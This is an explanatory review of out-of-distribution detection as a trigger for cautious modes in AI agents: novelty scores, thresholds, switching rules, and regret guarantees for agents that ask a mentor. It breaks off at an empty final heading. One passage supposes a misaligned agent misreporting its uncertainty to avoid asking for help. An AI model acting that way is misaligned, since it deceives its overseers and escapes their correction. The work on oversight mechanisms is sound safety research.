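# Out-of-distribution detection as a trigger for cautious behavior in AI agents

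## The proposal: notice the unfamiliar, then act cautiously

An AI agent trained on a limited set of situations may have to act in others. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to identify unfamiliar inputs, meaning those that come from a different distribution than the training data. Researchers developed it largely for image classifiers, which can decline to label an unfamiliar picture. When an input looks too unfamiliar, an agent can switch from its task policy, the behavior it learned in training, to a cautious mode. In this mode, it stops, runs a simple routine that its designers assume to be safe, or asks someone for help. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes a driving system that raises an alert and hands control to a human when it meets a scene or an object absent from its training.

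The argument for building agents this way starts from the fact that training data can leave the right action undetermined. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley, Benjamin Plaut imagines a robot that has learned to make coffee on a counter holding only mugs and ingredients, then finds a vase there in deployment. Breaking the vase might be bad, good, or neither, and all three possibilities are consistent with everything the robot learned. A more skilled robot could steer around the vase more neatly or knock it aside faster, but its training would still give it no reason to prefer one to the other.

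Plaut grants that adding vases to the training data would deal with vases, but it would not prepare the agent for other objects that nobody thought of. Designers cannot list every situation an agent will meet in an open environment, and because the world keeps changing, some of those situations did not exist during training. Nor can designers count on the agent to generalize correctly to whatever they left out. AI systems often do generalize well, but in the vase case the training data are consistent with several incompatible generalizations and don't show which is right. An agent may even have learned a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training, a failure known as goal misgeneralization. A human who checked every action could stop the robot's arm, but agents will outnumber the people available to watch them, and people may react too slowly to check each action before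 it happens. Another AI system could supervise instead, but it can misgeneralize too.

Plaut proposes keeping human supervision but using it sparingly. The agent should ask for help when it recognizes that a situation is unfamiliar, so that one person can supervise many agents. Because people are slow to respond, the agent also needs a cautious way to act until help arrives.

Unfamiliarity differs from ordinary risk. Someone betting on a fair coin knows the odds and only has to decide whether to accept them, but the robot facing the vase has no odds to work with. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes choices under unknown odds in which many reasonable people deliberately choose in ways that don't maximize expected value under any set of probabilities.

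It is hard to say how many of the problems with deployed AI the proposal would address. Plaut cites neural networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays and did worse on X-rays from other hospitals, and a collision that US investigators traced in part to a self-driving car's inability to identify a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. These cases show that a change of circumstances causes errors, but not that a detector would have flagged the inputs in time, and a pedestrian outside a crosswalk is only slightly unusual. Plaut also excludes some failures, including those already present in training and harms that arise when several individually safe agents interact.

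A harder objection is that a misaligned agent, one pursuing aims its designers did not intend, would have reason to misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. Plaut accepts this, and replies that the method is meant for training agents to be uncertain about their own objective, which gives them a reason to ask, rather than for catching bad agents after deployment. This narrows the proposal considerably, to protection against honest ignorance. Another objection is that with too many agents per supervisor, even occasional requests become too many to handle. Plaut argues that in high-stakes work, nobody should deploy agents they cannot at least partly supervise. Commercial pressure may lead companies to do so anyway, so the agenda also covers caution without outside help.

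### Two papers from 2016

The idea is older than Plaut's agenda. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that has never seen a pet and tries to wash the office animals with soap. They wrote that a system facing a new distribution should often perform well, and should recognize when it is performing badly so that it can take conservative actions or ask for human input. Methods for acting conservatively under uncertainty already existed, but Amodei and colleagues knew of no one who had combined them with methods for detecting OOD failures.

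A few months later, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed a simple detector in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. It uses a number that classifiers already produce. A classifier's final "softmax" step turns its raw outputs into probabilities over the classes, and the detector uses the largest of these. Taken literally, this probability is a poor measure of confidence. A network trained on handwritten digits, when shown random noise, gave its top digit an average probability of 91%. The probability works much better for ranking inputs, because it tends to be lower on unfamiliar or misclassified images than on those the network classifies correctly.

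Hendrycks and Gimpel measured the ranking with the AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. With a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, their score separated those photographs from pictures of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95, so the scene would score as more unfamiliar in 95 of 100 random pairs. The AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, so it does not show which threshold an agent should use. Hendrycks and Gimpel also warned that it is less than ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other, as familiar inputs presumably do in most deployments.

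Out-of-distribution detection is related to problems such as anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) found in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that these fields have much in common but had developed separately.

### What counts as unfamiliar

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it doesn't. For a classifier trained on photographs of animals, a new photograph of a dog is in-distribution and a photograph of a car is OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used set of benchmarks, formally defines one distribution as OOD relative to another if nearly all of the first's probability lies where the second has almost none.

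That definition compares whole distributions, but a detector has to classify one input at a time, and the boundary is less clear for single inputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of test photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. Deciding at which step the photographs became OOD involves a choice.

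Brightening is an example of covariate shift, in which inputs look different but the right answers do not change. In symbols, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y|x), the rule connecting inputs to answers, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. The vase on the coffee counter is an example of semantic shift, in which the inputs include a kind of thing that was absent from training. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a bicycle in front of a driving system that has no category for bicycles.

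Researchers disagree about whether covariate shift should trigger a detector. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as in-distribution, since it is still a dog, and want the classifier to handle the blur without the detector flagging it. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* treats nightfall as worth flagging, because performance may drop even when every visible object is of a known kind. The disagreement reflects different aims, which *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes as detecting new classes and detecting failures. A failure detector should accept the blurry dog only if the classifier labels it correctly. This standard is more useful for an agent, because it would let a delivery robot keep working at dusk if it can still see well enough, and would stop it if it can't, which is the more serious problem.

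Inputs also vary in how unfamiliar they are. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs plainly do not. For a classifier trained on photographs of airplanes, birds and trucks, a photograph of an apple is near-OOD and a handwritten digit is far-OOD. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), separated them by type of shift, with near-OOD images differing from the training set only in content and far-OOD images differing obviously in style as well. For ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, Zhang and colleagues found it hard to separate the two by meaning, so they sorted the test sets by how difficult they were for detectors. On that benchmark, "near-OOD" means nearly the same as "hard to detect", and weak results on near-OOD inputs are partly a result of how the test sets were sorted.

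### From score to switch

At each step, the agent receives an input x, and a detector computes a novelty score S(x), which is higher for less familiar inputs. (Negating the softmax baseline's top probability gives such a score.) If S(x) is below a threshold λ, the agent follows the task policy; otherwise, it enters the cautious mode. Detector benchmarks stop at this comparison, but its value to an agent depends on what the agent does next and when. A score that crosses the threshold just after the arm has hit the vase is correct but too late to prevent the collision.

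Switching also has a drawback. A false alarm puts the agent in the cautious mode on an input that the task policy would have handled well, as when a robot halts before a puddle it could have rolled through. Even a low rate adds up over a long task: an agent that raises a false alarm on 1% of its inputs will do so about ten times in a thousand steps. Hodge and colleagues therefore advise designers to write down measurable targets, a given false-positive rate at a given detection rate, before they build the system.

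After the switch, the agent's simplest cautious mode is to abstain, which assumes it has a null action that does no harm. The coffee robot probably has one, since a motionless arm won't break anything. But Amodei and colleagues observe that suddenly stopping "may be anything but passive" for a robot carrying a heavy box, and a software agent that quits halfway through moving a database may leave the database in a worse state than if the move had been finished or never started.

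A fallback policy replaces the null action with a routine, such as landing a drone. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot helicopter that gains altitude whenever it gets too close to the ground, and note that such hard-coded rules work well when the dangers are few and the designers know them all in advance. But the trigger is supposed to fire in situations the designers did not foresee, so the fallback has to be safe on inputs for which nobody chose it. Landing a drone, for example, works well over an empty field but poorly over a lake.

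The last cautious option is to ask a mentor, which can be a human or a stronger system. This works only if the mentor is available, replies in time and has a good answer. Amodei and colleagues point out that an urgent situation may leave no time to ask, and that it can be unclear what to ask when outputs are complicated. In one design Plaut describes, the mentor takes over for the rest of the task, and in another the mentor only demonstrates what to do in the current state. With either design the agent may have to wait for a reply, so it usually still needs a null action or a fallback policy in the meantime. Plaut and coauthors have proved guarantees for both asking and abstaining, but the proofs assume that the agent can measure unfamiliarity exactly.

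### Unfamiliar is not the same as harmful

A novelty score responds to unfamiliarity. The designer cares about harm, and the two can come apart in either direction.

| | Task policy would act safely | Task policy would do harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | Agent carries on, as it should | Agent carries on and does harm |
| **Unfamiliar input** | False alarm | Switch can prevent the harm |

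Even with the perfect detector that the table assumes, the trigger helps in only one of the four cells, where unfamiliarity and harm coincide. Guérin and colleagues tested how much this matters for image classifiers by simulating a perfect OOD detector and counting how many of a classifier's errors it would catch. Such a detector is easy to simulate on a benchmark because the experimenter knows where every image came from. Over 27 OOD test sets and two network designs, it missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases. It did best on images of new classes, where it raised no false alarms because a classifier cannot be right about a class for which it has no label. On images that the researchers had brightened, blurred or deliberately altered to mislead the network, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

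These figures depend on the mix of inputs, and a large share of unfamiliar images makes the detector look better. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 6% of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. Given 10,000 of each, it makes 10,600 errors, and a perfect detector catches 10,000 of them, or 94%. With only 100 unfamiliar images among the same 10,000 familiar ones, it makes 700 errors and the detector catches 100, or 14%. An advocate of the proposal can fairly answer that some errors are more serious than others. Developers have had a chance to find the familiar errors in testing and decide that they are acceptable, while nobody has examined the unfamiliar ones. But the case for the proposal then depends on unfamiliar errors being worse, since they may well be the minority.

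Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) study software that finds the runway in images taken during landing. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, they also treat OOD status as at best a rough proxy for error. They recommend separate monitors for inputs unlike the training data and for signs that this particular model is failing.

The vase belongs in the bottom row of the table, which an agent can in principle work out from its own training data. The column depends on the owner's opinion of the vase, so the agent has to ask.

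## How novelty scores are computed and turned into a switch

Most novelty scores measure one of four things: how probable an input is, how confident a network's output is, how far the input lies from the training data, or how much several models disagree about it. Each type of score has different training requirements, and each can miss unfamiliar inputs that another would catch.

Papers also differ in whether a high score means that an input is novel or familiar. Many compute a confidence score, which is higher for more familiar inputs, and flag an input when the score falls below the threshold. Reversing the sign converts one kind of score into the other, but it is easy to get the sign wrong. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark for agents that can hand control to an expert, describes some of its scores inconsistently. One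 confidence score has a minus sign in the main text but not in the appendix. According to the main text, a distance-based detector calls the expert when its score is high, but according to the appendix, it does so when the score is low. Developers who reuse a detector should first check whether it gives high or low scores to inputs they know to be familiar.

### Density

The most literal approach is to estimate how probable each input is. Developers train a generative model on the same inputs as the agent, without needing labels for them. The model assigns each input x a density p(x), and the score is the negative log-likelihood:

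S(x) = −log p(x)

The score rises as the density falls, and halving the density adds about 0.69.

In practice, some of these generative models assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. Salehi and colleagues report this for autoregressive models, which build up an image piece by piece. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that even a perfect model would not be enough. A detector needs the probability that an input came from some other distribution, which depends on the input's density under that distribution divided by its density under the training distribution. A generative model provides only the second density.

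Li and colleagues use single numbers to show that a correct model of familiar data can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs than a wrong one. Familiar inputs come from a bell curve centered on 0 and unfamiliar ones from a bell curve centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model is centered on 0, so it scores each input by its distance from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centered far to the left, scores larger numbers as more unfamiliar and raises the AUROC to about 0.92. But choosing that model requires knowing where the unfamiliar inputs lie, which a designer doesn't know.

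Some detectors use reconstruction error instead of a density. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it, and the score is the difference between the original and the copy. The method assumes that a network trained only on familiar inputs will rebuild those well and others badly. Salehi and colleagues note that this often fails. If the copy is perfect except that it is shifted by one pixel, the error can be large even though the picture shows the same thing.

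### Output confidence

Output-based detectors, such as the softmax baseline, need no training beyond the classifier's own. The classifier's last layer gives each class i a raw output fᵢ(x), called a logit, and softmax converts the logits as follows:

pᵢ(x) = exp fᵢ(x) / Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x)

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline gives the novelty score −maxᵢ pᵢ(x). Another option is the entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ(x) log pᵢ(x), which is highest when all the probabilities are equal. An agent that chooses from a fixed list of actions can use the same formulas, with actions in place of classes.

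Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed computing the score from the logits directly, as an "energy":

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp fᵢ(x)

When one logit is much larger than the rest, the energy is close to minus that logit. Energy therefore depends on how large the logits are, while softmax depends only on the gaps between them. Two inputs to a three-class network show the difference:

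| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| **Logits** | 8, 1, 0 | 2, −5, −6 |
| **Largest softmax probability** | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| **Entropy** | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Energy** | −8.0 | −2.0 |

Each logit of the second input is 6 lower than the corresponding logit of the first. Softmax cancels this shared difference, so the two inputs have the same probabilities and no threshold on softmax or entropy can separate them. An energy threshold of −5 would flag the second input and accept the first.

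Liu and colleagues show that the log of the largest softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy and a large top logit, which partly cancel when added. A network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave a familiar photograph a top probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 for the photograph and −7.11 for the house number.

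Liu and colleagues argue that familiar inputs have low energy because training raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others. Low energy on familiar inputs is a common by-product of training, but the usual training loss does not require it. That loss is the negative log of the correct class's softmax probability, so it too depends only on the differences between logits. If the first class is correct for both inputs in the table, their losses are identical.

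*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) recommends a simpler score with the same advantage, minus the largest logit, as a baseline for large problems. When many classes are similar, softmax can split the probability for an ordinary image among several of them, which makes the image look unfamiliar. The largest logit does not shrink when a similar class also has a large logit.

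All these scores come from a network that has learned only to tell the training classes apart. Li and colleagues argue that softmax and related scores measure uncertainty about which known label to assign, not about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. A photograph from the training distribution may have an uncertain label because it contains several objects. A classifier for cats and dogs may also label an airplane with high confidence if the airplane has features the classifier uses to tell the two animals apart. The energy score can help when the airplane's logits are small, but not when they are as large as a cat's.

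### Distance

Distance-based scores measure how far a new input's features lie from those of the training data. The features, h(x), are a list of numbers that the classifier computes from each input one step before the logits. Training tends to give inputs of the same class similar features.

For the Mahalanobis score, which *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced to this field, developers run the labeled training data through the network and record the mean features μᵢ of each class. They then compute one covariance matrix C, which describes how features vary around their class means. The score is the squared distance to the nearest mean, measured relative to that variation:

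S(x) = minᵢ (h(x) − μᵢ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μᵢ)

Suppose the features vary independently, with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 3 in another. An input 3 units from the nearest mean scores 9 if it lies in the first direction, but only 1 if it lies in the second, where that distance is normal. All classes share one covariance matrix because separate estimates would be unreliable with few examples per class.

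If each class forms a bell-shaped cloud with the same covariance, the Mahalanobis score is twice the negative log-density under the nearest class, apart from a constant. *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection* (2022) describes the score as a widely used approximation of density, adopted because estimating densities directly is intractable in high dimensions. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) subtracts from the score the distance to a single cloud fitted to all the training data, so that variation common to every class counts for less.

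The clouds may not be bell-shaped. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that their network's features failed a statistical test for this shape, and proposed a score that assumes no shape at all. They rescale each feature vector to length 1 and store the vectors for the whole training set. For a new input, the detector computes the distance to every stored vector and sorts the results, and the score is the distance to the k-th nearest:

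S(x) = ‖z(x) − z₍ₖ₎‖, where z(x) = h(x) / ‖h(x)‖

Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for a dataset with ten classes and k = 200 for one with a hundred. With k = 1, one stray training example could make an odd input look familiar. The method needs no labels beyond those used to train the classifier, but it needs the training data, which a developer building an agent on someone else's model may not have. Speed is a smaller obstacle, since approximate search software can search billions of vectors in milliseconds.

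Deep SVDD (support vector data description) trains a network specifically for detection instead of borrowing a classifier's features. It needs only familiar inputs, without labels. The network φ learns to map them close to a fixed center c, and the score is the squared distance from that center:

S(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

*Unsupervised Deep One-Class Classification with Adaptive Threshold based on Training Dynamics* (2023) describes two versions. In the simpler one, the same expression is the training loss. The other also learns a radius R and minimizes νR² + max(0, ‖φ(x) − c‖² − R²), averaged over the training data. The first term shrinks the sphere, the second penalizes familiar inputs that fall outside it, and ν sets the balance between them. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) measures the score from the edge of the sphere, so any input that scores above zero lies outside.

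A Deep SVDD network can reach zero loss by mapping every input to c, but it then detects nothing. Salehi and colleagues report that networks trained for too long do collapse in this way. Because the training data contain no unfamiliar inputs, the collapse cannot be detected from the training loss.

The other distance scores depend on features that the network learned for its task, and these may leave out whatever makes an input new. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. The coffee robot could have the same problem. Its task never required it to represent vases, so its features for a counter may be nearly the same with or without a vase.

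How the features are prepared can matter as much as the formula. The Mahalanobis score was at first unstable on ImageNet, but normalizing the features later fixed much of the problem. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found that the best-performing scores changed with the geometry of the trained network's features, so a developer cannot safely choose a score based on its results on another model.

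### Disagreement

The vase was a problem because the robot's training data were consistent with several ways of behaving around it. An ensemble tries to make that visible. Developers train M models on the same task from different random starting points, give each the same input, and measure how far their outputs spread. For numerical outputs, such as steering angles, the score is the variance around the average output f̄(x):

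S(x) = (1/M) Σₘ ‖fₘ(x) − f̄(x)‖²

For probabilities, there is a standard way to separate disagreement from ordinary doubt. Let H stand for entropy, p̄(x) for the average of the models' probabilities, and pₘ(x) for those of model m:

S(x) = H(p̄(x)) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ(x))

The first term is the total uncertainty. The second is the average uncertainty within each model, called aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from inherently ambiguous inputs. Subtracting the second from the first gives the score, which measures epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from not having enough data to decide between models. If two models both give "left" and "right" a probability of 50%, the total is 1 bit and the score is 0, because their predictions are identical. If one gives "left" 99% and the other gives "right" 99%, their average prediction is still 50% each, but the score is about 0.92 bits.

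An ensemble multiplies the compute needed to train and run the agent, and it detects novelty only if its models generalize differently. Models with the same architecture and training data may all learn to ignore vases. Li and colleagues add that detection can get worse with more familiar data, because the range of plausible models narrows and those that remain agree on unfamiliar inputs too. With a simplified Bayesian classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection deteriorated as the training set grew.

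Agents offer something else to disagree about. A dynamics model predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and a proposed action. Developers can train several on the agent's own experience and use the variance of their predictions as the score, with ŝₘ for the state that model m predicts and s̄ for the average prediction:

S(s, a) = (1/M) Σₘ ‖ŝₘ − s̄‖²

This score is high where the agent has little experience, but it can miss a change in how the environment works. If someone waxes a floor that a robot has crossed a thousand times, all the models will predict the same wrong outcome, so the score stays low. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) calls this environment-based unfamiliarity and distinguishes it from state-based unfamiliarity, where the agent reaches a state it rarely met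 in training. The paper's detector is meant to catch both by measuring error instead of variance. It uses several autoencoders trained on transitions from one state to the next, and flags a transition when all of them reconstruct it worse than a cut-off set on familiar transitions.

An agent can compute the variance before it acts, by passing a proposed action through the models, but it can compute the error only after it sees the result. An alarm based on the error may still come in time if it follows a small slip on the waxed floor, but it comes too late to save the vase if the first surprising transition is the vase breaking.

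### Setting the threshold

Developers usually set the threshold from scores on familiar data, because they have no sample of the inputs they failed to foresee. They choose an acceptable false alarm rate α, compute scores for n familiar inputs, sort them from lowest to highest, and take the score at position n(1 − α). With 1,000 inputs and α = 0.05, the threshold λ is the 950th score. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) applies this procedure to nearest-neighbor distances and treats α as the type 1 error (false alarm) rate. The n inputs should not come from the detector's training data, because scores on that data tend to be too low and would set a threshold that new familiar inputs exceed too often.

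The procedure controls how often familiar inputs trigger the switch, but not how many unfamiliar inputs the detector misses. The miss rate depends on scores the developers have never seen. With the same threshold and false-alarm rate, the detector misses no unfamiliar inputs if they all score above λ, and 95% of them if they score just like familiar ones. When Li and colleagues set thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar ImageNet photographs, output-based scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

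Also, α does not limit false alarms on unfamiliar inputs. During a delivery robot's first winter, snow might push the novelty score of nearly every image over the threshold, including images of streets the robot could cross safely.

False alarms add up over a long task, so the false-alarm rate also has to suit the length of an agent's tasks. Developers can't tell from a per-step rate how many tasks will be interrupted, because alarms on successive camera images tend to cluster. They can instead record the highest score in each of many familiar tasks and set λ at the 95th percentile of those maxima, so that about 5% of familiar tasks trigger a switch. Under certain assumptions, conformal calibration turns such percentiles into formal guarantees. With the higher threshold, the detector misses more unfamiliar inputs.

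Danesh and colleagues choose thresholds by testing how they affect reward. For output-based scores, they run an agent on 64 training tasks and take every tenth percentile of its confidence scores as a candidate threshold. They then test each candidate with an undertrained copy of the agent as the novice and the fully trained agent as the expert. They choose the threshold with the highest average reward after subtracting a penalty for each step on which the expert acts. This method accounts for misses, because a struggling novice loses reward if it does not call for help. But the tests use familiar tasks, and an undertrained agent's mistakes on those may produce different scores from a well-trained agent's mistakes on unfamiliar tasks.

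### Fitting the switch to an agent

A detector for an agent can score several kinds of input, whereas one for a classifier has a single obvious choice. Danesh and colleagues tried Deep SVDD on the raw observation, the policy's internal features, its action probabilities, and every combination of these. The vase changes the raw camera image, but so does moving a mug or opening a curtain. The policy's internal features may filter out both the curtain and the vase. Action probabilities show only whether the policy is undecided, which can be harmless, as when two routes around an obstacle are equally good. In their benchmark, controllers trained with access to the test conditions usually did better when their inputs included the raw observations. Danesh and colleagues suggest that an agent trained only to work alone does not learn internal signals of uncertainty that are easy to extract.

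The argument for using energy is also weaker for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues' argument concerns networks trained to predict the correct label. Imitation learning is similar, since the agent learns to predict a demonstrator's actions. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the logits to earn reward, so there is less reason to expect large logits to indicate familiar states.

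Designers must also decide how long a switch lasts. The simplest rule keeps the agent in its cautious mode for the rest of the task. This is easy to reason about, but a single false alarm then affects all the remaining work. Danesh and colleagues instead compare the score with the threshold at every step, so the expert might act for a single step before the agent resumes. They note that most earlier systems for requesting help let an agent give up control but not ask for it back. Deciding at each step saves the expert's time, but if the score hovers around λ, control can pass back and forth between two policies with different plans. A common engineering remedy is to use two thresholds, so that the agent enters the cautious mode when the score rises above the higher one and leaves it only when the score falls below the lower one.

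Returning control to the task policy when the score falls works best if the cautious mode moves the agent somewhere familiar. A robot that stops in front of the vase keeps seeing it, so the score stays high and the robot never restarts unless a person intervenes. A mentor can steer the robot past the vase, but may use a route it never took in training, which keeps the score high after the danger has gone. The score can also fall too soon. If the camera turns away from the vase while the robot's arm is still beside it, the image looks familiar again and the task policy takes over.

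## Proofs about caution when the detector works

Theorists can assume that an agent measures unfamiliarity exactly and ask what caution would then guarantee. An exact detector is not enough, because the agent also needs a safe source of information or a safe way to do nothing, and similar situations must carry similar risks.

### Heaven or Hell

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use a problem they call "Heaven or Hell" to illustrate the basic difficulty. An agent has two actions that it has never tried. One permanently sets the reward at 1 per step, and the other permanently sets it at 0. The agent has no information that distinguishes them, so it can only guess. An exact detector doesn't help, because both actions are equally unfamiliar.

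Researchers measure such failures by regret, the total reward of some reference policy minus the total reward of the agent. An agent learns successfully if its regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so the average regret per step shrinks toward zero. In Heaven or Hell, a wrong guess reduces the total reward by about 1,000 units over 1,000 steps. The expected regret is therefore about 500 and doubles whenever T doubles.

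Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls such inescapable states "traps" and notes that they make sublinear regret impossible even when the agent has only a finite list of possible environments to consider. Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error, either because someone resets it periodically or because it can reach every state from every other. Some researchers instead judge the agent only on how well it does from its current state onward. Plaut and colleagues observe that an agent in Hell is optimal by that standard, since all its actions are now equally bad.

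### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give the agent a mentor. At each step t the agent receives an input xₜ and either chooses an action yₜ or asks, in which case the mentor shows what they would do. Each action has a payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) between 0 and 1, which is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm. The chance of getting through the whole task is the product of the payoffs:

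μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T)

Over many steps, multiplying payoffs penalizes small risks much more than averaging them does. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 on every step has an excellent average, but only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. Regret in this model is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret, not just the average, to approach zero as T grows, while the share of steps on which the agent asks also approaches zero. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never observes a payoff, because in reality one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

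To use those answers in new situations, the agent needs some link between one situation and another. The paper calls this link local generalization:

|μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here πᵐ(x) is the mentor's action in situation x. The left side is how much the chance of avoiding catastrophe in situation x changes if the agent copies what the mentor did in situation x′ instead of doing what the mentor would do in x. The right side is the distance between the two situations multiplied by a constant L. If L is 0.01 and two kitchen counters are 0.2 apart, copying the mentor's action from one to the other lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.002.

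Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalization alone is not enough. For any algorithm that asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps, there are cases in which the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one. They build such a case by dividing the inputs, which range from 0 to 1, into many equal sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one doesn't help the agent choose in the next section. The other action is slightly dangerous in the middle of the section and harmless at its edges, which keeps the payoffs smooth. The number of sections lies between the number of questions and the number of steps.

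Suppose that L is 1 and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, with about 31,600 sections. At least 97% of the sections never contain a question, and in those the agent guesses wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess has, on average, less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing catastrophe, but the agent makes nearly half a million of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about 2%. These errors occur on inputs fairly close to ones the mentor has already answered, and a threshold loose enough to avoid asking the mentor too often would flag none of them.

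The agent can succeed if the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn. Formally, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class with finite VC dimension, and the inputs must not cluster too tightly. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. The condition on inputs is unnecessary if the class has finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of simplicity. In the bad case above, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

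The algorithm combines a standard learning method with a check for unfamiliarity. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy. On a small random share of steps, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that would have acted differently. On the remaining steps, it picks a policy at random with probability proportional to its weight. It then finds the stored input nearest to the current one on which the mentor took the action this policy proposes. If that input is farther away than a threshold, the agent asks the mentor; otherwise it takes the proposed action.

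The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits the loss from each one to L times the threshold. Familiarity depends on the proposed action as well as the situation. If the mentor has reached left at a similar counter but has never reached right at one, an agent that proposes to reach right must ask the mentor. The agent starts with no training data, so only the mentor's earlier answers can make a case familiar.

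Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. With one dimension and a million steps, these formulas give a regret of 0.01 and questions on 10% of steps. With ten dimensions, they give 0.52 and 72%. The agent becomes self-sufficient only over very long deployments. The threshold also depends on T, so an agent meant for a longer deployment has to be stricter from its first step.

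### When actions change what comes next

In that model, regret compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so it misses cases where the agent's action leads to a state so bad that even the mentor could do little. The 2025 paper covers such cases with a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends on the current state and action. Some states may be inescapable, and nobody resets the agent. Regret now compares separate runs of the mentor and the agent from the same starting point, so if the agent ends up in Hell while the mentor reaches Heaven, the regret is T − 1.

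Plaut and colleagues bound this regret by splitting it into what the agent loses by being in worse states than the mentor and what it loses by acting worse than the mentor would in the states it reaches. The harder step is to show that the agent's states stay close to the mentor's. The agent never observes payoffs, so its behavior can't depend on them, and the earlier guarantee holds for every smooth payoff function at once. That includes functions built from the chance of entering a particular set of states. An agent that does nearly as well as the mentor on all of these functions must visit roughly the states that the mentor would. Its regret in the new setting is then at most T + 1 times its regret in the catastrophe model. This bound is sublinear because the regret in the catastrophe model approaches zero.

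The proof needs a second version of local generalization, in which copying the mentor's action from a similar state leads to nearly the same probabilities for the next state. Under this assumption, both the regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first guarantee of its kind for infinitely many states. Kosoy had earlier bounded the regret of an agent that asks for help, but only for a finite number of possible environments, each with finitely many states. In that setting, an agent with enough time could ask about every state. For ten dimensions and a million steps, the new formula still implies asking on about half the steps. Plaut and colleagues present their algorithm as a proof of possibility, not a practical tool, and suggest that an initial set of demonstrations would greatly reduce the need to ask.

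### Abstaining without a mentor

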